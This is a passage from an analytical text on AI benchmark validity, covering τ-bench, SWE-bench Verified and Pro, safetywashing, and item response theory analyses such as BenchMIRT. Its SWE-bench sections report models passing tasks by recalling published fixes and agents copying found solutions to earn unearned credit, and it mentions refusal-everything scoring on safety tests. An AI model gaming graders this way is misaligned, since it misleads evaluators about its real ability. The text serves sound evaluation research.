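V₁ measures how closely the benchmark's tasks match an ideal sample of the ability, V₂ how well results with simulated users agree with results with real ones, and V₃ how reliably the judges score the outcome. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If a test loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. In this model the losses multiply, so even perfect grading can't make up for bad tasks or unrealistic customers.

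For τ-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62, because a null agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. He sets V₂ at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is 1 minus the average gap that Seshadri and colleagues found for each group. He leaves V₃ undefined because it measures agreement between judges, and τ-bench has a single automatic rule, so agreement would be perfect even when the rule is wrong. He therefore doesn't calculate a total, and he presents the formula as a conceptual model that he hasn't proved.

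The first two numbers shouldn't be combined, because the null score comes from the airline tasks and the simulator results come from the retail tasks. Their product for speakers of Standard American English is about 0.55. With the retail null score of 6%, V₁ would be 0.94 and the product about 0.83. Calculated the same way, V₂ would be only about 0.92 even for a test with real customers, because Zhou and colleagues found an average gap of 8.1 points between groups of real people.

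A more basic objection to multiplying Caban's three quantities is that nothing shows they are successive shares of the same thing. They are a distance between sets of tasks, a measure of agreement between results, and a measure of agreement between judges. Multiplying fractions makes sense when each is a share of what the previous stage left, as when 80% of applicants pass one exam and half of those pass the next.

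Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so a benchmark doesn't have a fixed amount of it. The airline refusal tasks are reasonable evidence that an agent avoids forbidden changes, because a null agent does avoid them, but poor evidence that it can help customers. A single V₁ of 0.62 can't be right for both claims. The causal account of Borsboom and colleagues doesn't support multiplication either, since it treats a test as valid or not valid.

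Errors can also cancel out. The tasks that a null agent passes raise the airline score, while a confused simulated customer can lower it. The three layers are still worth checking, but a separate result for each is more useful than their product. A developer who sees a null score of 38% knows to fix the grader, and one who sees a large gap between simulated and real customers knows to work on the simulator.

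## SWE-bench Verified: fixing software or recalling published fixes

An agent that does nothing can pass some τ-bench tasks, but it would score zero on SWE-bench Verified, where every task requires a change to a program. However, programmers fixed all of the suite's bugs in public, mostly years ago, so an agent that passes a task may have worked out the repair or remembered it from its training data.

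### What the 500 tasks contain

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task pairs an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted there, with the change that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the change. It doesn't see the grader, which runs two groups of the project's own tests on the edited code:

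- tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it
- tests that passed both before and after, which show whether the agent has broken something else

The agent has to pass all of them. Its code doesn't have to match the original fix, known as the gold patch.

Some of these tasks had vague issues or tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this subset as a more reliable measure of "AI models' ability to solve real-world software issues". AI companies soon quoted scores on it in most of their announcements of new models.

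In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from the five largest projects. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) 4%. The engineers who reviewed the tasks estimated that someone familiar with the code could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. These estimates may be optimistic, since engineers who tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

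The selection rules explain much of this. A change could enter SWE-bench only if it came with new or modified tests, which favours small, self-contained bugs. OpenAI's reviewers then removed the issues that were hard to understand. That made the grading fairer, but it also removed the work of finding out what somebody wants, which takes a good deal of an engineer's time. The suite also includes almost no system design or building of large features. In Messick's terms, it underrepresents software engineering. Brand and Denain describe it as a test of fixing small, well-described problems in Python code, and OpenAI's phrase about solving software issues fits that description much better than the suite's name does.

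### Why OpenAI stopped using the suite

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected working solutions, 18.8% had tests that covered things the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

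The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, where unfair tests are bound to be more common. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the suite. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, so the best agents had very little room to improve. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, but they had examined only 40 tasks in detail.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the data types that programmers have written into their code. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so an agent could make the diagrams work correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

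A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the opposite fault. A programmer fixed three problems in one function in a single change. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, a missing solution to a certain kind of equation. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Both faults favour an agent that remembers the original change. Nobody can deduce the name `get_annotation` from the issue, but a model may have seen it in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

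OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The published examples are of uneven quality:

- Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the exact lines that the fix had changed. This is hard to explain unless it had seen them.
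- Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word. But the fix deleted that comment, so it was part of the code that every agent receives with the task.
- GPT-5.2 produced the condition that the fix had added. But its prompt already described what the fix should achieve, and it put the condition where it would lock out users who log in with something other than a username.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall, or how much recall raised their scores. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, and that this could help them pass the faulty tests. Epoch AI now labels the suite "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but still uses 484 of the tasks in its own evaluations.

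### Separating recall from skill

One way to detect recall is to withhold information that an agent should need, much as testers took away the graphical interface on OSWorld. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. They used issues from Verified, from the rest of SWE-bench, from the same projects at a later date, and from seven other popular Python projects, such as pandas and PyTorch. The results for o3, the most accurate model on Verified, were:

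| Source of the issues | Correct file named | Correct file named, without issues that contain file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

The 76% looks like strong evidence of recall, but a model could also score high in other ways. Some issues name the file, but the gaps remain in the right-hand column, which excludes those issues. A model may also know how Django is organised, as any experienced Django programmer does, and make a good guess. But that knowledge should help just as much with newer issues from the same projects, where o3 did 17 points worse.

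Verified's issues may also be easier to trace to the right file because OpenAI selected the clearest ones. That could explain the drop from 76% on Verified to 69% on the rest of SWE-bench, but not why o3 did 10 points better on the rest than on newer issues, since nobody had selected either group for clarity. The experiment doesn't rule out that newer issues are harder or involve files that didn't exist when the model was trained.

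Models' advantage on SWE-bench seems to come more from particular published issues than from the benchmark's 12 projects. Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards those projects, but their results give this little support. Four of the ten models did better on the outside projects than on newer issues from SWE-bench's projects, and two did equally well.

Finding the file is only the start of a repair, so these percentages don't show how many tasks an agent passes from memory. Testing complete repairs on tasks newer than the model gives a better indication, because the model can't have memorised fixes that hadn't been written when it was trained. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that keeps collecting new GitHub tasks and runs every model in the same simple agent framework. However, a lower score on new tasks may only mean that they are harder. GPT-5.4-mini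 passed 46.8% of Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer tasks, and there is no way to tell how much of that gap is due to recall.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided this problem by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote some code without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might be renamed `LedgerSuite` everywhere it appears. The researchers checked that the bug was still there and that the other tests still passed.

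| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Most of the effect came from the new names, which alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issues made almost no difference. With disguised code, the agents searched much longer for the right place to make a change. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

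The disguise could also hurt performance by making code harder to read, since it replaces informative names such as `QuerySet` with misleading ones such as `LedgerSuite`. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks as well, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 17.3% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. But losing the same share of passes as on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer, a difference that chance could easily hide. More convincingly, the number of actions rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, so poor readability alone is unlikely to explain the extra searching. This control used only one model.

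Even if the drop is entirely due to familiarity, not all of it should count against the agents. Knowing a framework such as Django is part of software engineering, though remembering the fix for a particular bug isn't. The experiment can't separate the two, but a company with private code would benefit from neither, so the disguised score is a better guide for it. The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole score as recall. Some of the remaining passes may still come from memory, because an agent can recognise a famous bug under a new name.

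### Wrong patches that pass

The tests also accept code that doesn't work. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. The original test has values missing from both the horizontal and the vertical data. One agent's patch passed by removing the missing values from each list separately. But when a value is missing from only one list, the two lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

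Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran them on both the original fix and the patches that agents had submitted. When a patch behaved differently from the original fix, two of the researchers checked whether the old tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests for 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed the old tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

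They also repaired the program that reads the test results, which had confused the names of some tests when a result ran over two lines. This exposed 79 wrong patches, and the two corrections together exposed 169, counting each patch once.

With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents (24%) on the December 2024 leaderboard changed rank. Zhu, in the conference talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describes this as a change in 24% of the top 50 ranks and attributes it to the stronger tests alone. The scores changed little, with the top ten agents losing between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points each. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the second-place agent. Many agents' scores were so close that a few wrong patches could reorder them. The method can only check tasks that at least one agent has solved, and it may have missed other weak tests.

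A patch can also do what the issue asks and still not be good enough for the project. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed patches that had passed and would have turned many of them down. METR also had maintainers look for valid patches that the grader had rejected, and they found them on only 1 of 27 issues. This suggests that overly strict tests are much less common across the whole suite than among the difficult tasks OpenAI deliberately chose for its audit.

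### Answers that agents find during a run

An agent can also come across an answer while it is working. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks for shortcuts of this kind. They counted a score as misleading only if the records established three things:

1. **Exposure.** The benchmark made something available, such as a published answer, that could replace the ability being tested.
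2. **Use.** The record shows how the agent's run involved it.
3. **Credit.** The grader rewarded the result.

An agent therefore doesn't count if it opens a file it shouldn't have seen but doesn't use it. Faulty graders are an exception. If an empty answer earns full marks, the score is misleading even though the agent exploited nothing, as with the null agent on τ-bench.

To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

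G = score with the shortcut − score without it

G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the five cases where it could be calculated, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. These were the cases where a fair comparison happened to exist, including two reported by another benchmark's developers, so they show how bad the problem can get but not how bad it usually is.

Misleading scores were most common on Frontier Science, a suite of science problems, and on AutoLab. Of 960 Frontier Science runs, 494 passed, and 331 of those (67.0%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs (66.7%) had misleading scores. No other group of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had none.

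SWE-bench Verified had a rate of 21.7% (23 of 106 runs) and SWE-bench Pro, a newer suite, 10.8% (14 of 130). The researchers chose these runs because they looked suspicious, so the rates for all runs are probably lower. But the language model that judged the records missed 9 of 38 known cases in a check on Frontier Science. The audit also doesn't cover answers a model remembers from training, because a run's record can show an agent looking something up but usually not remembering it. The two SWE-bench rates are therefore separate from the contamination OpenAI found.

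### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released as a harder alternative. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. They come from roughly forty projects, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, compared with Verified's 12. In its memory tests, OpenAI also found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

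But Pro's tasks, like Verified's, come from past changes to existing projects, and they have the same kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of all 731 tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer inspection. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the suite), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

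The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions.

The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for only about 70 points of that score, so at least 10 must come from broken ones. Some of those points could come from lax tests that accept incomplete work, some from lucky guesses, and some from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

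Other audits found similar problems at different rates. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 of the tasks and had a language model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve uses these figures to promote its own suite, DeepSWE, and 30 tasks is a small sample. Its percentages also refer to patches, whereas those in the other audits refer to tasks.

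Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits, including the requirements that hidden tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This record would be easy to add to existing suites and would show how much an agent's rank depends on the broken tasks, but it wouldn't remove the published answers.

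OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing AI. DeepSWE already takes this approach, with 113 original tasks, typically one per project. Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 5 of the 111 DeepSWE runs they audited. Agents had found shortcuts, but none of the five runs involved a published answer.

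## BenchMIRT: finding from score patterns what safety and reasoning tests measure

Most of the evidence so far came from people who read tasks, wrote extra tests or went through agents' records. Another source is the table of which models passed which questions. If the same models tend to pass the same questions, those questions may depend on the same ability, and nobody has to decide beforehand what that ability is. Researchers have applied this idea mainly to sets of questions and prompts, and some of the most disputed results concern safety tests. If the models with the best "safety" scores are also the best at mathematics and logic puzzles, the safety score could measure safety, general ability or a mixture, and a developer might be able to raise it just by training a larger model.

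### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
2. They reduced each model's 12 scores to one number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This number captured 70.8% of the variance in the scores.
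3. They compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The general tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with them as strongly is no more distinct from general ability than another general test. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

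| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the passage gives the answer | Comparison for the ambiguous questions | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
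| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. They don't count WMDP as open to this, because more capable models score worse on it. That makes sense if the worry is misleading publicity. But WMDP's correlation of −0.88 with general ability is as strong as evidence of what the test measures as 0.88 would be, since WMDP ranks the models in nearly the reverse order of their general ability.

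The scoring rule alone can make a calibration score correlate with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Across chat models answering MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlates with accuracy at 0.96, while root-mean-square calibration error correlates at only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

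A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Similarly, newer models may have had both more general training and more safety training. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate with general ability, in which case they expect the property to improve as models do. The sample is also small. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40, the highest that Ren and colleagues call "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

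### Item response theory, with one ability and with several

A correlation between benchmarks treats each one as a single number, so it can't show that half the questions depend on one ability and half on another. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives every question its own description. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

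P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses this version to choose the most informative question to give a model next.

Some questions separate strong from weak models better than others do. The two-parameter version accounts for this by multiplying θ − b by a number called the discrimination. With a discrimination of 2, the same two models pass 88% and 12% of the time. With a discrimination near 0, both pass about half the time, so the question is almost useless for telling them apart.

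A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted chances of passing fit the recorded passes and failures as closely as possible.

One ability may not be enough. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives the example of a mathematics test that mixes fluent calculation with conceptual reasoning. The version for several abilities is:

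P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·θ + d)))

θ is a list of a model's abilities, and a is a list of weights for how strongly the question depends on each ability. The product a·θ multiplies each ability by its weight and adds the results. A higher d means an easier question.

Take a question from a safety benchmark with weights of 0.3 on safety and 1.2 on reasoning, and with d = 0. Model A is one unit above average in safety and average in reasoning, and Model B is the reverse:

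- Model A: 0.3 × 1 + 1.2 × 0 = 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of passing.
- Model B: 0.3 × 0 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of passing.

The less safe model does better on a safety question. A benchmark made up of such questions would rank B above A.

### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies this version to 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The program received no labels for what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 called safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when the team repeated the analysis from scratch.

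The calculation doesn't determine whether a higher number on a dimension means more or less of the ability it measures. Reversing the sign of every model's safety ability and every question's safety weight leaves their products unchanged, so all the predictions stay the same. In Ai2's results, a lower number on the safety dimension means a safer model. WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that test refusals, correlates with that dimension at −0.90, so it is strongly related to safety.

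BBQ, the test of social bias, correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, which agrees with what Desai and colleagues found by comparing rankings. The 0.85 is good evidence that BBQ scores depend heavily on reasoning. The −0.06 is weaker evidence against BBQ than it looks, because several of the ten safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and even a perfect test of social bias could be unrelated to refusal.

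BBQ's total score can hide a difference between its two kinds of question, for which Ren and colleagues found opposite correlations. WildJailbreak has the same problem. Of its 2,250 prompts, 2,000 are harmful, and results on them follow the safety dimension. The other 250 only look harmful, and a model should answer them. Results on those follow reasoning more closely, presumably because a model has to understand a request to see that it is harmless. If all prompts count equally, a model that refuses everything scores 89%, much as a null agent passes τ-bench's refusal tasks.

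BenchMIRT also separates the parts of HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on direct requests, such as one for a phishing email, and on requests with added context follow the safety dimension. Scores on copyright questions, such as one asking for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", follow it much less closely.

Many of the questions add little information, since keeping only 10% of them, or roughly 3,400, gave nearly the same picture of the models and benchmarks. The plain average score is slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models will rank on unseen questions, so BenchMIRT is more useful for finding out what a benchmark measures than for choosing the best model. Ai2 also warns that a developer could use the estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass. The 100 models date from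 March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ from one another in other ways.

### Is safety one ability?

BenchMIRT has a single safety dimension, but analyses that cover only safety tests find several. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks and then looked for common factors behind these abilities across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three together explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

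An average safety score can mislead when it combines tests that reward strict refusal with tests that penalize it. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate with each other at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and it correlates with the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. If a model starts refusing more of everything, its scores will rise on the first two tests and fall on the third, and the average of the three would rise as if the model had improved.

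In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even a single benchmark measures only one thing, using results for 81 models published on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, still separated the models well enough to analyse.

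The team hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tested how well different statistical models predicted them. The best single-ability model gave the actual result a typical probability of about 72%, and a model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests raised this to 77%. These percentages are converted from the paper's log-loss values of 0.322 and 0.258. One ability is therefore not enough, and the copyright questions seem to be the main reason. When the researchers removed them, using two abilities instead of one raised the probability only from about 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorised the words. BenchMIRT also separated the copyright questions, using a different set of models, which makes the finding more convincing.

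Mixing these behaviours can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 questions. Matching them separately for each kind of request reduced this to one. This is consistent with the overall score combining different behaviours, but matching on a narrower set of questions can also hide real differences between developers.

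### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each question demands instead of inferring it from scores. They wrote 18 scales for this: 11 for cognitive abilities, 5 for areas of knowledge, and 2 for how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

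GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across scales. Many benchmarks required abilities they weren't supposed to measure, or lacked a good range of difficulty in the ability they were supposed to measure. TempReason and TruthQuest each target a single area, but often required high levels of ability in others too. Most benchmarks required no spatial reasoning and no understanding of other people's minds.

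The scales can also be used to profile a model's abilities. To measure Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, the researchers kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher. They defined ability as the demand level at which the model would pass half the time, which was 4.3. The model averaged 62% on these questions. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. A profile can explain a failure. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Predictions based on the demand ratings were more accurate on new benchmarks than those from the other methods the researchers tried.

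A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas factor analysis can give different results when they add models. A rating's weakness is that it describes what a question appears to demand. A rater might mark OSWorld's spreadsheet task as demanding a lot of screen reading, although an agent can fill the cells with a short script. A table of scores might reveal this shortcut if agents that are bad at reading screens keep passing the task.

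### What a table of scores can't separate

Score patterns can distinguish two abilities only if some models are better at one and some at the other. Suppose that each model's safety ability equals its reasoning ability, t. A question with a weight of 0.3 on safety and 1.2 on reasoning then gives a total of 1.5t, and so does a question with the weights swapped. We couldn't tell which one tests safety, however many questions we used. Real models come close to this for many abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested economic benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores.

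*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten common benchmarks. As with Desai and colleagues' reasoning and knowledge tests, this result doesn't show that the models have only one ability. BenchMIRT could separate safety from reasoning presumably because developers train models of similar strength to refuse more or less often.

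Score patterns can't reveal an ability that no question requires or one that every model has. The second limit is why Stewart and colleagues had to set aside the three saturated datasets. If applied to ELT-Bench, the method couldn't reveal that web scraping is missing, and with current agents it would reveal almost nothing about loading data.

Researchers also have to name the dimensions themselves, and the names can be wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' "contextual harm" factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade answers by searching for set phrases. The factor could therefore reflect the scoring method as much as the content, a problem that also arose in Desai and colleagues' comparison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their names as summaries of the patterns, not validated constructs, and say they can't clearly tell from their data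 whether there are two dimensions or three.

### How far the method carries over to agents

Agent suites have far fewer tasks than the 34,000 questions in BenchMIRT, and each run costs much more, so fewer models have results. Even ordinary benchmarks don't fit the method well. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that these benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams the standard statistical tools were designed for, and that models' abilities may form clusters.

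Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply item response theory to agents, mostly for other purposes. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate a coding agent's full score from a subset of tasks. The basic formula it starts from includes only one ability, so that formula can't test whether a suite measures more than one.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) comes closer to the question of what a score measures. It splits an agent's ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, into a part for the language model and a part for the agent framework. The estimates for the language models correlated at 0.974 with estimates from runs that all used the same framework. However, the data cover 38 models in only 112 model-framework combinations, or about three frameworks per model, and one of the three was usually that shared framework.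 The paper acknowledges that this may explain the high correlation.

Another way to get more data is to divide long tasks into smaller ones. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) applies item response theory to diagnostic subtasks for science agents. Scoring ELT-Bench by column instead of by pipeline could provide 2,494 items rather than 100, but columns in the same table often fail together, and the standard formulas assume that results are independent once ability is known.

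*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also applies the simpler correlation method to agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks. General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. After the researchers controlled for knowledge, no safety score correlated significantly with success on those tasks. However, with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could have missed a substantial one.

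Agent scores may not reflect the same general ability as scores on question sets. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between general tests, such as MMLU and MATH, and agent suites, including SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench. Agent work may need different skills, but correlations also shrink when the models in a sample are similarly strong.

ELT-Bench shows how a statistical analysis of agents' scores could lead researchers to misname a skill. In 2025, a misplaced password could make an agent fail nearly every pipeline. An analysis of those results might well find a strong dimension shared by all the loading tasks. A researcher who looked only at the scores might call it "data extraction", although the agents' records would show that it was mostly knowledge of one field in a configuration file.

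Stewart and colleagues' comparison of developers may be easier to adapt. On OSWorld, researchers could match agents with and without coding actions on overall ability, then look for tasks that the coding agents pass more often, which would be the tasks where running code helps most. The comparison would need task-by-task results and enough agents in each group. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer, which they describe as a practical rule, not a tested minimum.

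## Mapping benchmark tasks to human jobs and to legal risk categories

A coverage map can reveal work that no benchmark task includes, which a table of scores can't do. The map of ELT-Bench treated all parts of data engineering alike. Weighting each part by its share of the work would also show how far the mix of tasks is from the mix of work.

### Building a weighted map

1. List the parts of the work, using a source with no stake in the benchmark. For jobs in general, researchers often use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations in nearly 18,800 task statements and groups these into broader activities. In an example from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), "Compile financial data to prepare quarterly budget reports" belongs under preparing financial documents, which belongs under documenting or recording information.
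2. Weight the parts, for instance by their share of working hours. O*NET has importance ratings on a five-point scale, but an important task may take little time, and *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) reports that 26 occupations have no ratings at all.
3. Ask several people to assign the benchmark's items to the parts, working separately. Decide beforehand how to count an item that belongs to more than one part.
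4. Report how well these raters agree, after correcting for chance.
5. Compare each part's share of the items with its share of the work.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a survey shows how data engineers divide their hours among four parts of the job, and raters have assigned a suite's 100 items to the same parts.

| Part of the work | Share of work | Share of items | Ratio of items to work | Smaller share |
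|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 30% | 5% | 0.17 | 5% |
| Loading | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 15% |
| Transformation | 30% | 80% | 2.67 | 30% |
| Upkeep | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A ratio of 1 means that a part has as many items as its share of the work would suggest. Transformation has more than two and a half times as many, and extraction has about a sixth. The overlap sums up the whole map in one number, by adding the smaller share in each row:

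overlap = 5% + 15% + 30% + 0% = 50%

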